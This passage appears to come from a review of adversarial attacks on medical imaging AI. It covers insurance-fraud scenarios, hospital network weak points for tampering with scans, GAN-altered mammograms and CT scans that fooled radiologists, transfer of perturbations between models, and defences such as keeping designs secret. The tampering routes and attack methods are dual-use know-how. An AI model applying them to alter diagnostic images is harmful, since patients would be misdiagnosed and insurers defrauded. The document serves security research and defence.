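This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the insurer would adopt a classifier and check whose image it has received, yet would not check whether the file has changed. If the camera recorded a digital fingerprint of each photograph when it was taken, comparing fingerprints would reveal a faint perturbation as easily as a crude one.

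Fear of getting caught may not lead doctors to choose perturbations either. Finlayson suggests that doctors would hesitate to send an insurer an overtly fake image but might feel comfortable rotating one, or choosing the most favourable of several photographs. A rotated photograph is easy to explain because a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle, but a computed noise pattern has no innocent explanation, and Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues themselves call it overt fraud. A doctor who wants deniability would therefore do better to rotate the image, and could find a rotation that works by trial and error.

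On the road, a subtle attack could last longer than an obvious one. Other drivers will notice a bag over a stop sign and may report it, while a sign that people can still read might stay in place for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that deniability and later detection may benefit attackers, who do not strictly need either. The extra time matters to an attacker who wants to cause many errors, but hardly at all if the aim is a single crash. Driving also lacks an obvious counterpart to the doctor who submits images every day and earns more when the model gives a particular answer.

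### Evidence of real attacks

Little has been published on whether anyone has carried out such an attack, and much of it is about other fields. In 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote in *Science* that sophisticated adversarial attacks had not yet been found in health care. The first autonomous diagnostic system had received US marketing approval only a year earlier, so there had been little to attack.

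The 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues covers machine-learning security more broadly. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues could not identify an attacker who computes gradients to craft real-world attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites them for the absence of any concrete evidence of such attacks, but only in network intrusion, where attackers try to get past software that monitors computer traffic.

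*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews "real-world" attacks, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS, and gives several reasons why a case may exaggerate the risk. In some cases, academics attacked a production system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants.

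None of this rules out attacks on hospitals or cars. A misdiagnosis caused by a perturbed medical image would look like an ordinary one, and investigators could not identify the cause without the original file or some other record of the change. But because no case is known, estimates of the risk are based on experiments and arguments about motive.

### From the scanner to the model

An outsider has to reach the image before the software reads it. In a typical hospital, a workstation next to the scanner sends each scan over the internal network to a central archive, the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), where radiologists retrieve it. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) identify points along this route where an attacker could change a scan, including the scanner's workstation, the network, the archive and the radiologist's computer. Patients and outside doctors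 also bring some scans to the hospital on discs.

The researchers documented weaknesses at several of these points. A search engine for internet-connected devices listed 1,849 medical image servers and 842 PACS servers that anyone could reach from the internet. Some archive software and scanners had built-in passwords, and hospitals rarely updated their scanners' software. In 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security disclosed that one line of Philips CT scanners had flaws that took little skill to exploit. Staff are also a risk. A report that the researchers cite attributes 56% of cyberattacks on health care to insiders.

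With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tested one route. They took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the network, then scanned a medical dummy. The scan crossed the network twice, first as an unencrypted copy for an internal viewing service and again as a copy for the archive, which was also readable even though it used a protocol meant to encrypt it. Within ten minutes, the device also picked up the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

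This was a single hospital, but its archive supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its customers did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was not common practice. DICOM, the standard file format for medical scans, lets a scanner sign each file digitally so that later changes can be detected, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen any archive that used this feature. These findings date from 2019 or earlier, and hospitals may have improved since.

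An attacker with access to the hospital network has the scans but not necessarily the diagnostic model, so transfer would still be useful. The attacker would also have to alter each scan before the model or the radiologist opens it, and a universal perturbation would save the time needed to compute a new one for each scan. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a dishonest ophthalmologist could also apply a universal perturbation as a patch on the camera's lens. The file would then contain the patch from the moment the camera created it, so neither a signature nor a stored fingerprint would reveal any tampering. However, the patch would appear on every photograph and be obvious to anyone who looked at them.

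### Altered mammograms

A faint perturbation leaves the disease visible, so it may not deceive a hospital where radiologists read every image. *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) points out that if the software reports a healthy breast but the radiologist can see a tumour, the disagreement may reveal the attack. This protection depends on the radiologist judging the image independently, so it does not help when an insurer's software reads the image alone.

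Zhou and colleagues therefore studied an attack meant to deceive both the software and the radiologist. They collected 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, 366 of whom had breast cancer, and trained a classifier on 80% of the data. They then built one image generator that added cancerous-looking tissue to mammograms of healthy women and another that removed cancerous tissue from mammograms of women with cancer.

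Zhou and colleagues trained each generator as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the generator's altered images from genuine ones. The generator improves by making images that the discriminator classifies as genuine. To speed up training, the researchers started the discriminator as a copy of the trained classifier with a new final layer. The generators therefore learned partly from the weights of the model they were meant to fool, so the results do not measure transfer. The researchers suggest that an attacker could train such generators on other hospitals' mammograms, but they did not test this.

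The test set had 74 images with cancer and 364 without. Before the alteration, the classifier labelled 44 of the images with cancer and 319 of those without correctly. The researchers counted how many of these correct labels changed afterwards.

| Alteration | Correct before | Changed after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer removed | 44 | 42 | 95.5% |
| Cancer added | 319 | 209 | 65.5% |
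| Both | 363 | 251 | 69.1% |

Removing cancer from an image is probably harder than the results suggest. The classifier had missed 30 of the 74 real cancers before any attack, so it already tended to label images as healthy.

The researchers also made lower-resolution versions and concluded from the AUC that high-resolution fakes were more likely to fool the classifier. They labeled each fake as the class it was supposed to imitate, so a high AUC meant a successful attack. The AUC was 0.94 at high resolution and 0.79 at low resolution. But the low-resolution fakes changed 240 of 346 correct answers (69.4%), practically the same share as the high-resolution ones, so the higher resolution improved the ranking of the fakes without changing more diagnoses.

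Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether individual mammograms were genuine. They first judged 436 images, half of them fake. Next they studied 100 examples, each showing a genuine image, its altered version and the difference between them, and finally they judged 440 new images, half of them fake. The table gives the percentages of high-resolution images they identified correctly before and after this training.

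| Reader (years of experience) | Fakes, before | Fakes, after | Genuine, before | Genuine, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29 | 30 | 94 | 85 |
| 2 (13) | 51 | 65 | 65 | 49 |
| 3 (12) | 35 | 51 | 100 | 97 |
| 4 (7) | 71 | 70 | 94 | 95 |
| 5 (less than 1) | 44 | 27 | 61 | 65 |

Only Reader 3 clearly benefited from the training. Reader 2 spotted more fakes afterwards but also called about half of the genuine mammograms fake, so had mostly become more suspicious. Reader 5, the least experienced, got worse at finding fakes. Years of experience do not explain the differences, since the reader with seven years did best and the one with 14 found the fewest fakes before training.

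Zhou and colleagues consider the false alarms tolerable, which is doubtful if altered images are rare. Suppose an attacker has altered 10 out of 100,000 mammograms, and a radiologist performs as well as Reader 4 did after training. The radiologist would find 7 of the 10 but would also flag about 5,000 genuine images, which is more than most clinics could investigate for long.

Radiologists may notice fewer fakes at work than the study suggests, because its readers were looking for them. But they may also notice more, because in a clinic they can compare an image with the patient's earlier mammograms and medical history. Nobody asked the readers for a diagnosis, so the study does not measure how many patients they would have misdiagnosed.

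### Altered CT scans

Mirsky and colleagues did ask radiologists for diagnoses. They also used GANs, one to add lung cancer to CT scans and one to remove it, but trained them without targeting a diagnostic model. Each network learned to fill in a small cube missing from a three-dimensional scan. They trained the first on nodules between 10 and 16 millimetres wide, which may be cancerous, and the second on tiny benign ones. Software then cut a cube out of a scan, filled it in, matched the surrounding noise and pasted it back.

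Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 complete scans without knowing that the researchers had altered any of them. They made one mistake in 60 readings of the untouched scans. They diagnosed cancer in 29, 30 and 30 of the 30 scans with added cancer, and missed it in 28, 27 and 26 of the 30 scans with cancer removed. They agreed that a third of the added cancers called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist remarked on anything odd, which was some noise in one scan.

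The researchers also ran the scans through the model that had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer. It reported cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules and in 4 of the 30 from which they had removed cancer, so their statement that it misdiagnosed every altered patient is slightly exaggerated.

These scans showed convincing nodules or convincing healthy tissue, so a model that reads scans well should be deceived by them. Unlike errors caused by a faint perturbation, the model's errors here do not depend on features that people ignore. The scans fall outside the usual definition of an adversarial example because people misread them too. An attacker who already controls a hospital's network does not need a surrogate that resembles the target, and the radiologist is likely to agree with the software's wrong answer.

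Warning the radiologists about the attack helped somewhat. In a second trial, held after the warning, they examined 20 scans, five of each type, and still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added cancer and 87% of those with cancer removed. The trial was too small to give precise percentages, but it suggests that missing tissue is harder to notice than extra tissue, even for someone looking for it.

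Mirsky and colleagues also tried a simpler forgery. They cut nodules out of real scans and used software to paste them into healthy ones without adapting them to their new surroundings. One radiologist, who knew that some scans were fake, identified all ten forgeries but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. The pasted nodules cut across airways, and their noise did not match the rest of the scan. This supports part of the argument that crude tampering is easier to detect, but the researchers did not test whether an unsuspecting radiologist would have noticed it.

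## How pre-training and training data change transfer between medical models

Finlayson and colleagues' transfer attacks on eye, chest and skin classifiers worked well, but their surrogate models had the same architecture, pre-training and apparently training images as the targets. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues varied these conditions to see how much an attack weakens when the attacker guesses wrong about the target's design or lacks its developer's data.

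### Imitating an outsider

The researchers used three public image collections. The first has 88,702 photographs of retinas, which they used to train models to detect diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer to a specialist. The second has 112,120 chest X-rays labelled with 14 kinds of abnormality. The third has 327,680 small microscope images of lymph-node tissue, some of which show breast cancer that has spread. For each task, they trained two convolutional networks, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121. Some copies started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet and others from random weights.

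To imitate an attacker without access to the model maker's data, the researchers set the test images aside and randomly split the rest into two equal parts, keeping each patient's images together. For the eye images, each part had about 39,000 photographs. In the main experiments, they trained the target on the first part and the surrogate on the same part, the second part, or half of the second part. In a further experiment, they trained the target on only a tenth of the first part.

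The attacker sent no queries. The researchers used the one-step gradient method and projected gradient descent with 20 steps, and averaged the results. They set ε to 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is 1% of the range, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, far below the usual 16. They compared altered and original images side by side and chose the largest value that still looked subtle in all three fields. At this value, the perturbation was visible on X-rays but almost imperceptible on the other images. No doctors took part in this check, and the researchers recommend a blind test with medical experts.

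Any noise can make an image harder to read, so as a control, the researchers moved each perturbation's values to random pixels, which keeps the amount of noise but destroys the pattern. At an ε of 0.02, this shuffled noise lowered the AUC by at most 0.01, so almost all the damage at that size came from the pattern. The pattern's effect would have been harder to isolate at a larger ε, because at 0.06, shuffled noise from the one-step method reduced the AUC on eye images from 0.86 to 0.73.

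### The effect of pre-training

The table gives the target's AUC when the surrogate was trained on the same medical images. For the X-rays, the AUC is an average over the labels.

| Target and surrogate | Eye | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pre-trained, same architecture | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pre-trained, different architectures | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
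| Random start, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start, same architecture | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random start, different architectures | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Pre-training increased transfer most on eye images. When a pre-trained target was attacked using a pre-trained surrogate of the same design, it rated practically every healthy eye as more likely to be diseased than every diseased one. With a surrogate of the other design, its AUC still fell to 0.24, compared with 0.44 for a randomly initialised target attacked using a surrogate of its own design. Pre-training increased transfer less on X-rays, and on lymph-node images the randomly initialised models were more vulnerable.

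The attacker also has to match the target's initialisation. When the researchers attacked the pre-trained eye model from a randomly initialised surrogate, it kept an AUC of 0.80 if the surrogate had the same architecture and 0.86 if it had the other. The pre-trained eye model was therefore fragile only to perturbations from a model with a similar history. The pattern was less clear on X-rays, where the pre-trained target fell to 0.55 and 0.59 against randomly initialised surrogates, so the attacker's wrong guess about pre-training protected it much less.

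Bortsova and colleagues noticed that adversarial examples transferred better between pre-trained models on datasets where pre-training helped more. Pre-training raised the AUC on unattacked images by 0.08 for eye images, where transfer was strongest, by 0.03 for X-rays, and not at all for lymph-node images. Three datasets are limited evidence for a general rule, and one of the later results does not fit it.

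### The effect of separate training data

The researchers next started all models from random weights and changed the surrogate's training images. Without an attack, the target models had an AUC of 0.86 on eye images, 0.75 on X-rays and 0.87 on lymph node images. In the table, "same" and "different" refer to the architecture.

| Surrogate's training images | Eye, same | Eye, different | X-ray, same | X-ray, different | Lymph node, same | Lymph node, different |
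|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target's own | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Separate, equally many | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Separate, half as many | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

Differences in architecture and training data had the largest combined effect on eye images. An attacker whose model had a different architecture from the target's and was trained on half as many images, none of them shared with the target, lowered the AUC only from 0.86 to 0.80. In the other two fields, a different architecture alone weakened the attack so much that separate data made little further difference.

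The two parts came from the same collection, so they contained the same mixture of clinics, cameras and patients. An attacker who trains a surrogate on another hospital's images would probably do worse than these figures suggest. But both attacks are basic, and newer methods that vary the image or average gradients transfer far better between ImageNet models. Those methods might recover part of the success an attacker loses by not having the target's training data.

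All the models in this comparison started from random weights, whereas a company is more likely to use a pre-trained network and train it on private images. In the experiment closest to this case, the researchers trained targets on small sets of about 3,900 eye photographs, 4,000 X-rays or 14,900 lymph-node images, and attacked them with adversarial examples made on surrogates trained on all of the second part of the data.

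| Target and surrogate | Eye | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, no attack | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Pre-trained, same architecture | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Pre-trained, different architectures | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Random start, no attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Random start, same architecture | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Random start, different architectures | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

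Bortsova and colleagues conclude that systems trained on private data are less susceptible to attack, other things being equal. That protection looks weak for pre-trained eye models, whose AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 even though the attacker had none of the target's images. The attack barely affected the randomly initialised eye model, but that model's AUC was only 0.61, not much better than guessing, so it had little accuracy to lose. A model trained from scratch on few images was both useful and hard to attack only on lymph nodes, where its AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.78.

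The lymph-node column also contains the exception to the researchers' rule. Pre-training made these models, which were trained on little data, slightly less accurate. Under the rule, transfer should not have increased, but it rose by a few hundredths. The rule may still hold for large effects.

### Why a shared start could increase transfer

Bortsova and colleagues think that pre-training brings the models' decision boundaries closer together, which is one of the general explanations of transfer. They suggest two possible reasons. Pre-trained networks of the same design start with identical weights and then train for less time, so their weights may stay similar. The networks may also keep some of the features they learned from ImageNet, and so react to the same patterns in a retinal image or an X-ray.

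Pre-training increased transfer between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 on eye images and X-rays, even though the two networks have different structures and so cannot start from the same weights. Identical starting weights therefore cannot fully explain the increase. The researchers take this as support for the shared-features explanation. They also argue that a network that gains much from pre-training must have kept much of what it learned there, which would account for the strong transfer on eye images. They did not compare the networks' internal features, so this remains an inference from the attack results.

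### Whether medical models are easier to attack

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* that medical models are easier to attack than models for everyday photographs. They ran white-box attacks on pre-trained ResNet-50 classifiers for eye images, chest X-rays and skin images. Projected gradient descent with an ε of only 1/255 reduced accuracy from 91.0% to 0% on eye images, from 94.0% to 0% on chest X-rays and from 87.6% to 0.4% on skin images. They noted that attacks on everyday photographs often need an ε above 8/255.

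That last figure comes from another paper and is for targeted attacks, which are harder, so the attacker's goal may explain some of the eightfold difference. Ma and colleagues found that chest X-ray classifiers with three or four classes were even easier to fool than one with two, but those attacks were also untargeted.

They offer two reasons for the vulnerability. The textures of living tissue may draw the network's attention to large areas unrelated to the disease, giving the attacker more pixels that can affect the output. They consider it more important that developers use networks built for the variety of ImageNet on much simpler medical tasks. The loss of such an oversized network rises very steeply around a medical image, so a tiny change to the image is enough to cause an error. A steep loss makes the target sensitive, but according to Demontis and colleagues' formula, an attacker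 without access to the target also needs a surrogate model whose gradient points in a similar direction.

Bortsova and colleagues reply that white-box tests are weak evidence of what an attacker without access to the target model can do. In their own tests without such access, the perturbations became visible before they caused most of the drop in performance. They add that perturbations of the same size ε are more visible on some kinds of image than on others, so comparing ε between fields does not show which models are easier to attack unnoticed.

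The comparison in the reply is sound, but the reply rests on Bortsova and colleagues' tests of different perturbation sizes, which used only randomly initialised models, whereas Ma and colleagues attacked pre-trained ones. When Bortsova and colleagues attacked pre-trained models for eye images, an almost imperceptible perturbation from a surrogate of the same design reduced the AUC to 0.00. Their results therefore support the reply for X-rays and lymph nodes, but not for a pre-trained eye model whose design and data the attacker has matched.

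Later papers often omit the attacker's level of access. *LatAtk*, which proposes an attack aimed at the diseased part of the image, repeats Ma and colleagues' conclusion as a general fact about medical images. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, likewise describes medical systems as much less stable than models for everyday photographs. Transfer tests also still favour the attacker in some respects. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) covers four medical datasets, seven attacks and five perturbation sizes, but tests each perturbation only on models from the same broad family as the surrogate, either convolutional networks or transformers.

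### Perturbations built from ordinary photographs

An attacker would normally compute a universal perturbation from many images like the target's, but hospitals restrict access to such images to protect privacy. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) found that attackers can use everyday photographs instead.

They attacked pre-trained classifiers for seven kinds of skin lesion, four conditions in cross-sectional retinal scans, and pneumonia in chest X-rays. The method starts with an empty perturbation and goes through 100,000 photographs from ImageNet. For each photograph, it computes a one-step attack on the diagnostic model and adds the result to the running perturbation, which must stay within a size limit. They then add the final pattern to medical images that were not used to make it. In an earlier paper,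 *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, the group had built such patterns from the medical training images.

Minagi and colleagues had full access to the target's weights and gradients. They computed each perturbation on the same diagnostic model they then attacked, after its medical training, but used no medical images to do so. The perturbations therefore transferred from photographs to medical scans, not from one model to another. As the researchers acknowledge in their discussion, this is a white-box attack, and its success rates do not show what an attacker without that access could achieve using a surrogate model.

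The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was right. With Inception-v3, perturbations made from photographs had fooling rates of about 80% for skin lesions, 50% for chest X-rays and 40–60% for retinal scans. Perturbations made from a second public collection of photographs worked about as well as those made from ImageNet, which was used to pre-train the network. Perturbations made from the medical training images were more effective than either.

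The 50% fooling rate on X-rays understates the damage, because the perturbation made the model classify nearly every X-ray as normal. Half of the test patients had no pneumonia, so their labels could not change, but the model now missed pneumonia in most of the other half. Minagi and colleagues attribute this to the photographs. The model had classified about 80% of them as pneumonia, so the algorithm could raise its fooling rate most by pushing these towards "normal".

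Targeted versions often worked too, but not on every architecture. A perturbation meant to make any skin lesion look like melanoma, as the fraudulent dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' scenario would want, succeeded on 97.1% of images with Inception-v3 and 96.0% with ResNet-50, but only 10.5% with VGG-16, hardly more than the 8.8% for random noise.

Minagi and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically get a model's weights, because research groups publish open-source diagnostic models, such as the COVID-19 detector COVID-Net, and hospitals may share models to avoid sharing patients' data. The attack is a real possibility for such models. For closed commercial software, they suggest only that an attacker might estimate the weights from the public network that the maker built on, and they did not try this.

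Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tested something closer to that case. They gave the attacker the public pre-trained network (the backbone) but not the model that someone had built on it. A network of this kind turns an image into a list of numbers that describe it, and later layers use this description to choose a label. The attack takes many small steps that make the description of the altered image as different as possible from that of the original:

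$$\max_{\delta}\; 1 - \cos\big(B(x),\, B(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{with no entry of } \delta \text{ larger than } \epsilon$$

Here B(x) is the backbone's description of image x. The attacker needs no labels or knowledge of the target's task. The researchers trained 352 models on 21 public backbones and found that this attack did better than almost all attacks that used surrogates built with partial knowledge of the target's training. In a separate test with one backbone, knowing its weights helped the attacker at least as much, on average, as knowing every detail of the target's training except the weights.

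The models classified everyday objects, pets and flowers, so these results may not hold for medical images, which look much less like the photographs used in pre-training. The claim that the attack beats a strong query attack also has limited support, because Arakelyan and colleagues allowed the query attack only ten queries per image, and they say such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

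### Keeping designs secret

Bortsova and colleagues' advice is for developers whose users might have a reason to manipulate the software's output and could alter its input unnoticed. Besides technical defences, they recommend withholding the architecture, the type of initialisation, the names of any public datasets used in training, and details of the patients and scanners. They also suggest using custom architectures instead of popular ones, initialising randomly instead of pre-training, and relying less on public data.

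This conflicts with an old rule of security engineering. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Computer scientists adopted this idea as the principle of open design. Saltzer and Schroeder, quoted in Shostack + Friends (2005), wrote that protection should depend on "specific, more easily protected, keys or passwords", and that secrecy is unrealistic for any widely distributed system. A hospital can replace a leaked password in minutes, but if the design of a diagnostic model leaks, the maker would have to train and test a new one.

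*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) asks researchers testing defences against adversarial examples to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence, though it accepts that developers may keep a limited amount of information secret. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says the attacker should at least know the architecture and the training algorithm, and be able to query the model. By that standard, the rows in Bortsova and colleagues' tables where the attacker used the wrong architecture should not count as evidence of security.

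*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) distinguishes two reasons a model may resist an attack. Few adversarial examples may exist near its inputs, or many may exist that the attacker fails to find, which is called obscurity. The eye model that kept an AUC of 0.80 against a mismatched surrogate fell to 0.44 against a well-matched one with the same ε, so damaging perturbations existed within that ε that the mismatched surrogate had failed to find.

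Bortsova and colleagues present secrecy only as a supplement to explicit defences, and they want developers to publish how they tested the software and on what data. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) also distinguishes obscurity as the main protection, which Kerckhoffs' principle warns against, from obscurity as one measure among many. It adds that decades of experience with secret designs show indirect harm, because opacity tends to make systems less robust. Saltzer and Schroeder favoured open designs because many reviewers could then examine them.

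Hiding a model's initialisation protects it only if attackers are likely to guess wrong. Many medical systems start from public ImageNet networks, so an attacker who knows nothing about a product would begin with a pre-trained surrogate and would usually be right. The attacker could also build the perturbation on several surrogates at once, some pre-trained and some not, a method that works well between ImageNet models. Bortsova and colleagues tested only one surrogate at a time. Withholding the details takes the maker little effort and may stop a careless attacker, but it would be unwise to count on it when deciding whether a product is safe to use for insurance claims.

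### The cost in accuracy

Random initialisation changes the model as well as hiding information, and in some fields it reduces accuracy. On eye images it lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.86, so the share of pairs in which the model ranks a healthy eye above a diseased one rose from 6% to 14%. With the small training set, the share rose from 12% to 39%. These errors would affect patients every day, whereas nobody has documented an attack of this kind on a hospital.

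If transfer does increase with the benefit of pre-training, giving up pre-training protects a model most in the fields where doing so reduces accuracy most. On lymph-node images, giving up pre-training would not reduce accuracy with the full training set, but made the models more vulnerable to a well-matched surrogate. Bortsova and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off and recommend random initialisation only if performance does not suffer much. Their own eye model would probably not meet that condition.

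Minagi and colleagues got more mixed results when they retrained Inception-v3 from random weights for six times as many rounds. Accuracy dropped from 87.7% to 79.2% on skin lesions but hardly changed on retinal scans and chest X-rays. The chest X-ray model became more resistant, with perturbations made from ImageNet photographs changing only 22.2% of its labels even at twice the earlier size. On retinal scans, perturbations of the doubled size changed 75.3% of labels, as many as perturbations made from the medical images did. Random initialisation therefore did not remove the weakness, and because the researchers doubled the perturbation size, the results don't show whether it reduced the weakness on retinal scans.

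A developer might avoid the dilemma by pre-training on medical images, which Minagi and colleagues suggest but did not test. The effect on accuracy is uncertain. *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026) found that models pre-trained on everyday photographs generated better brain scans than those pre-trained only on a radiology collection, but the same may not be true of classifiers, which diagnose scans rather than generate them. A network pre-trained on medical images would also have to stay private. If its maker published it and other companies built on it, an attacker could use it as a surrogate just as easily as an ImageNet model.

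## Newer architectures and shared base models in medical imaging

The diagnostic models that Finlayson, Bortsova, Minagi and their colleagues attacked were all convolutional networks, which slide small filters, often three pixels wide, across the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge, and later layers combine neighbouring responses into larger shapes. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, 256 of them for an image of 224 by 224 pixels in one common design, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A calculation called attention then updates each list using all the others, so distant parts of the image can affect each other from the first layer.

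These differences might limit transfer because the two kinds of network may respond to different details. A perturbation that exploits small sliding filters may not work on a network that compresses whole patches, and a convolutional network has no patch borders to exploit. In the tests on ImageNet photographs, a plain ten-step attack built on ResNet-50 rarely fooled a vision transformer, but the strongest attack usually did.

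### Transformers on tissue slides

In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) made an early case for transformers in medicine. They trained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer to distinguish three types of kidney cancer on digitised tissue slides from 897 patients, then tested both on slides from 249 patients in Aachen. Whole slides are too large for these networks, so the researchers classified 100 random tiles from each slide and averaged the results. They attacked both models with projected gradient descent, using each model's own gradients. The table gives the AUC.

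| Perturbation size ε | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.958 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 |

On a second task, distinguishing two types of stomach cancer, the largest of these perturbations reduced ResNet-50's AUC from 0.782 to 0.000, and the transformer was again more robust. A convolutional network with more weights and more pre-training was about as vulnerable as ResNet-50, so neither size nor the amount of pre-training seems to explain the transformer's advantage. The researchers found that the transformer had smaller gradients, which by Demontis and colleagues' formula should reduce the damage from any small perturbation. They concluded that developers of pathology software should build on transformers rather than convolutional networks.

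Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues did not measure transfer, because they never took a perturbation built on one network and tried it on the other. Their black-box attack was a query attack that tries square-shaped changes at random positions.

The perturbations were also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.0015 is less than 0.4 of a brightness level out of 255, so saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round every value back to the original and erase the attack. At an ε of 0.1, about 25 levels, the transformer's advantage nearly disappeared. Projected gradient descent succeeded on 64.0% of tiles with ResNet-50 and 60.9% with the transformer. The researchers considered this size less relevant because a person might notice it, but they based that judgement on one doctor viewing altered versions of three tiles. Most work on transfer uses perturbations between these two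 sizes, such as 8 or 16 levels, which they did not test.

The transformer's advantage also shrank against an attack that removes fine detail instead of adding noise. Depending on how much detail it removed, the attack succeeded on 45% to 62% of tiles with the transformer and 56% to 69% with ResNet-50. Resistance to one kind of perturbation is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another, and the choice of attack also affects transfer.

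### Transfer between models that outline organs

Segmentation software marks which parts of a scan belong to which organ or tumour. Malik, Saeed and colleagues tested how adversarial examples transfer between six models that segment three-dimensional scans in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024). UNet and SegResNet are convolutional networks, UNETR and SwinUNETR combine convolution with a transformer, and two versions of UMamba combine convolution with Mamba, a newer method that relates distant parts of an image with less computation. The researchers trained all six from random weights on the same scans.

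One of their datasets, BTCV, has 30 abdominal CT scans with 13 labelled organs. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is 100 if the model's outline matches the correct one exactly and 0 if the two do not overlap. Their "attack success rate" is the average fall in this score, not the share of scans on which the attack worked. The table gives the fall averaged over the five models other than the surrogate.

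| Surrogate | One-step attack | 20-step attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet | 3.4 | 1.3 | 43.4 |
| SegResNet | 6.2 | 4.4 | 40.3 |
| UNETR | 5.6 | 3.5 | 39.5 |
| SwinUNETR | 5.4 | 3.5 | 47.7 |
| UMamba-B | 6.5 | 4.1 | 42.4 |
| UMamba-E | 4.2 | 1.6 | 31.6 |

The 20-step attack, projected gradient descent with an ε of 8/255, lowered UNet's score by 43.7 points but the other models' scores by only 1.3. Random noise lowered the models' scores by 0.7 points on average, so the attack barely transferred. The one-step attack lowered UNet's score less and the other models' scores slightly more, which is consistent with the extra steps overfitting the attack to UNet. The models' random starting weights may also have reduced transfer, as they did in Bortsova and colleagues' experiments on eye images.

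The frequency attack treats each block of the scan as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail, and alters their strength instead of altering individual pixels. When the researchers kept only the broadest waves of the finished perturbation, the attack kept most of its effect. They suggest that these broad changes affect patterns many models use.

The comparison with the pixel attacks is not quite fair, because the frequency attack has a different limit and may change a pixel by more than 8/255. By a computed measure of visual similarity, the scans it altered were generally closer to the originals than those altered by the pixel attacks, except for MRI scans of the heart. This measure cannot replace radiologists' judgment, because they might notice a gradual change in shading that has little effect on the score.

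UNETR seems to be a difficult target for the frequency attack from every surrogate, perhaps partly because its score was the lowest to begin with. Perturbations built on UNet lowered SegResNet's score by 46.5 points but UNETR's by only 27.0. The difference between convolutional networks and transformers does not appear to be the main obstacle, because perturbations built on UNETR lowered the scores of the two convolutional networks (by 35.5 and 38.3 points) about as much as that of SwinUNETR, another transformer (36.2).

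Malik and colleagues attribute SwinUNETR's success as a surrogate to its mix of convolutional and transformer components. That explanation is doubtful because UNETR has a similar mix and was the second-weakest surrogate.

The frequency attack's advantage also depends on the data. On Hecktor, a set of 524 scans of head and neck cancers from seven hospitals, it lowered the other models' scores by only 6 to 10 points, compared with 12 to 16 for the one-step attack. An attacker who relied on the BTCV results would therefore have picked the weaker attack for Hecktor.

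### Networks that never learned the diagnosis

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* appears to show that transformers are more vulnerable than convolutional networks. It tests four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on images of tissue, skin, retinas and chests. On chest X-rays, transferred attacks had an average success rate of 52.8% among the convolutional networks and 100% among the transformers.

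These rates do not measure how often an attack would change a diagnosis, because the researchers used networks with ImageNet weights and did not train them on any of the medical tasks. The networks had learned to recognise animals and household objects but not diseases. The researchers counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success and did not report accuracy on unaltered images. They tested transfer only within each family, so the results do not show whether perturbations transfer between convolutional networks and transformers.

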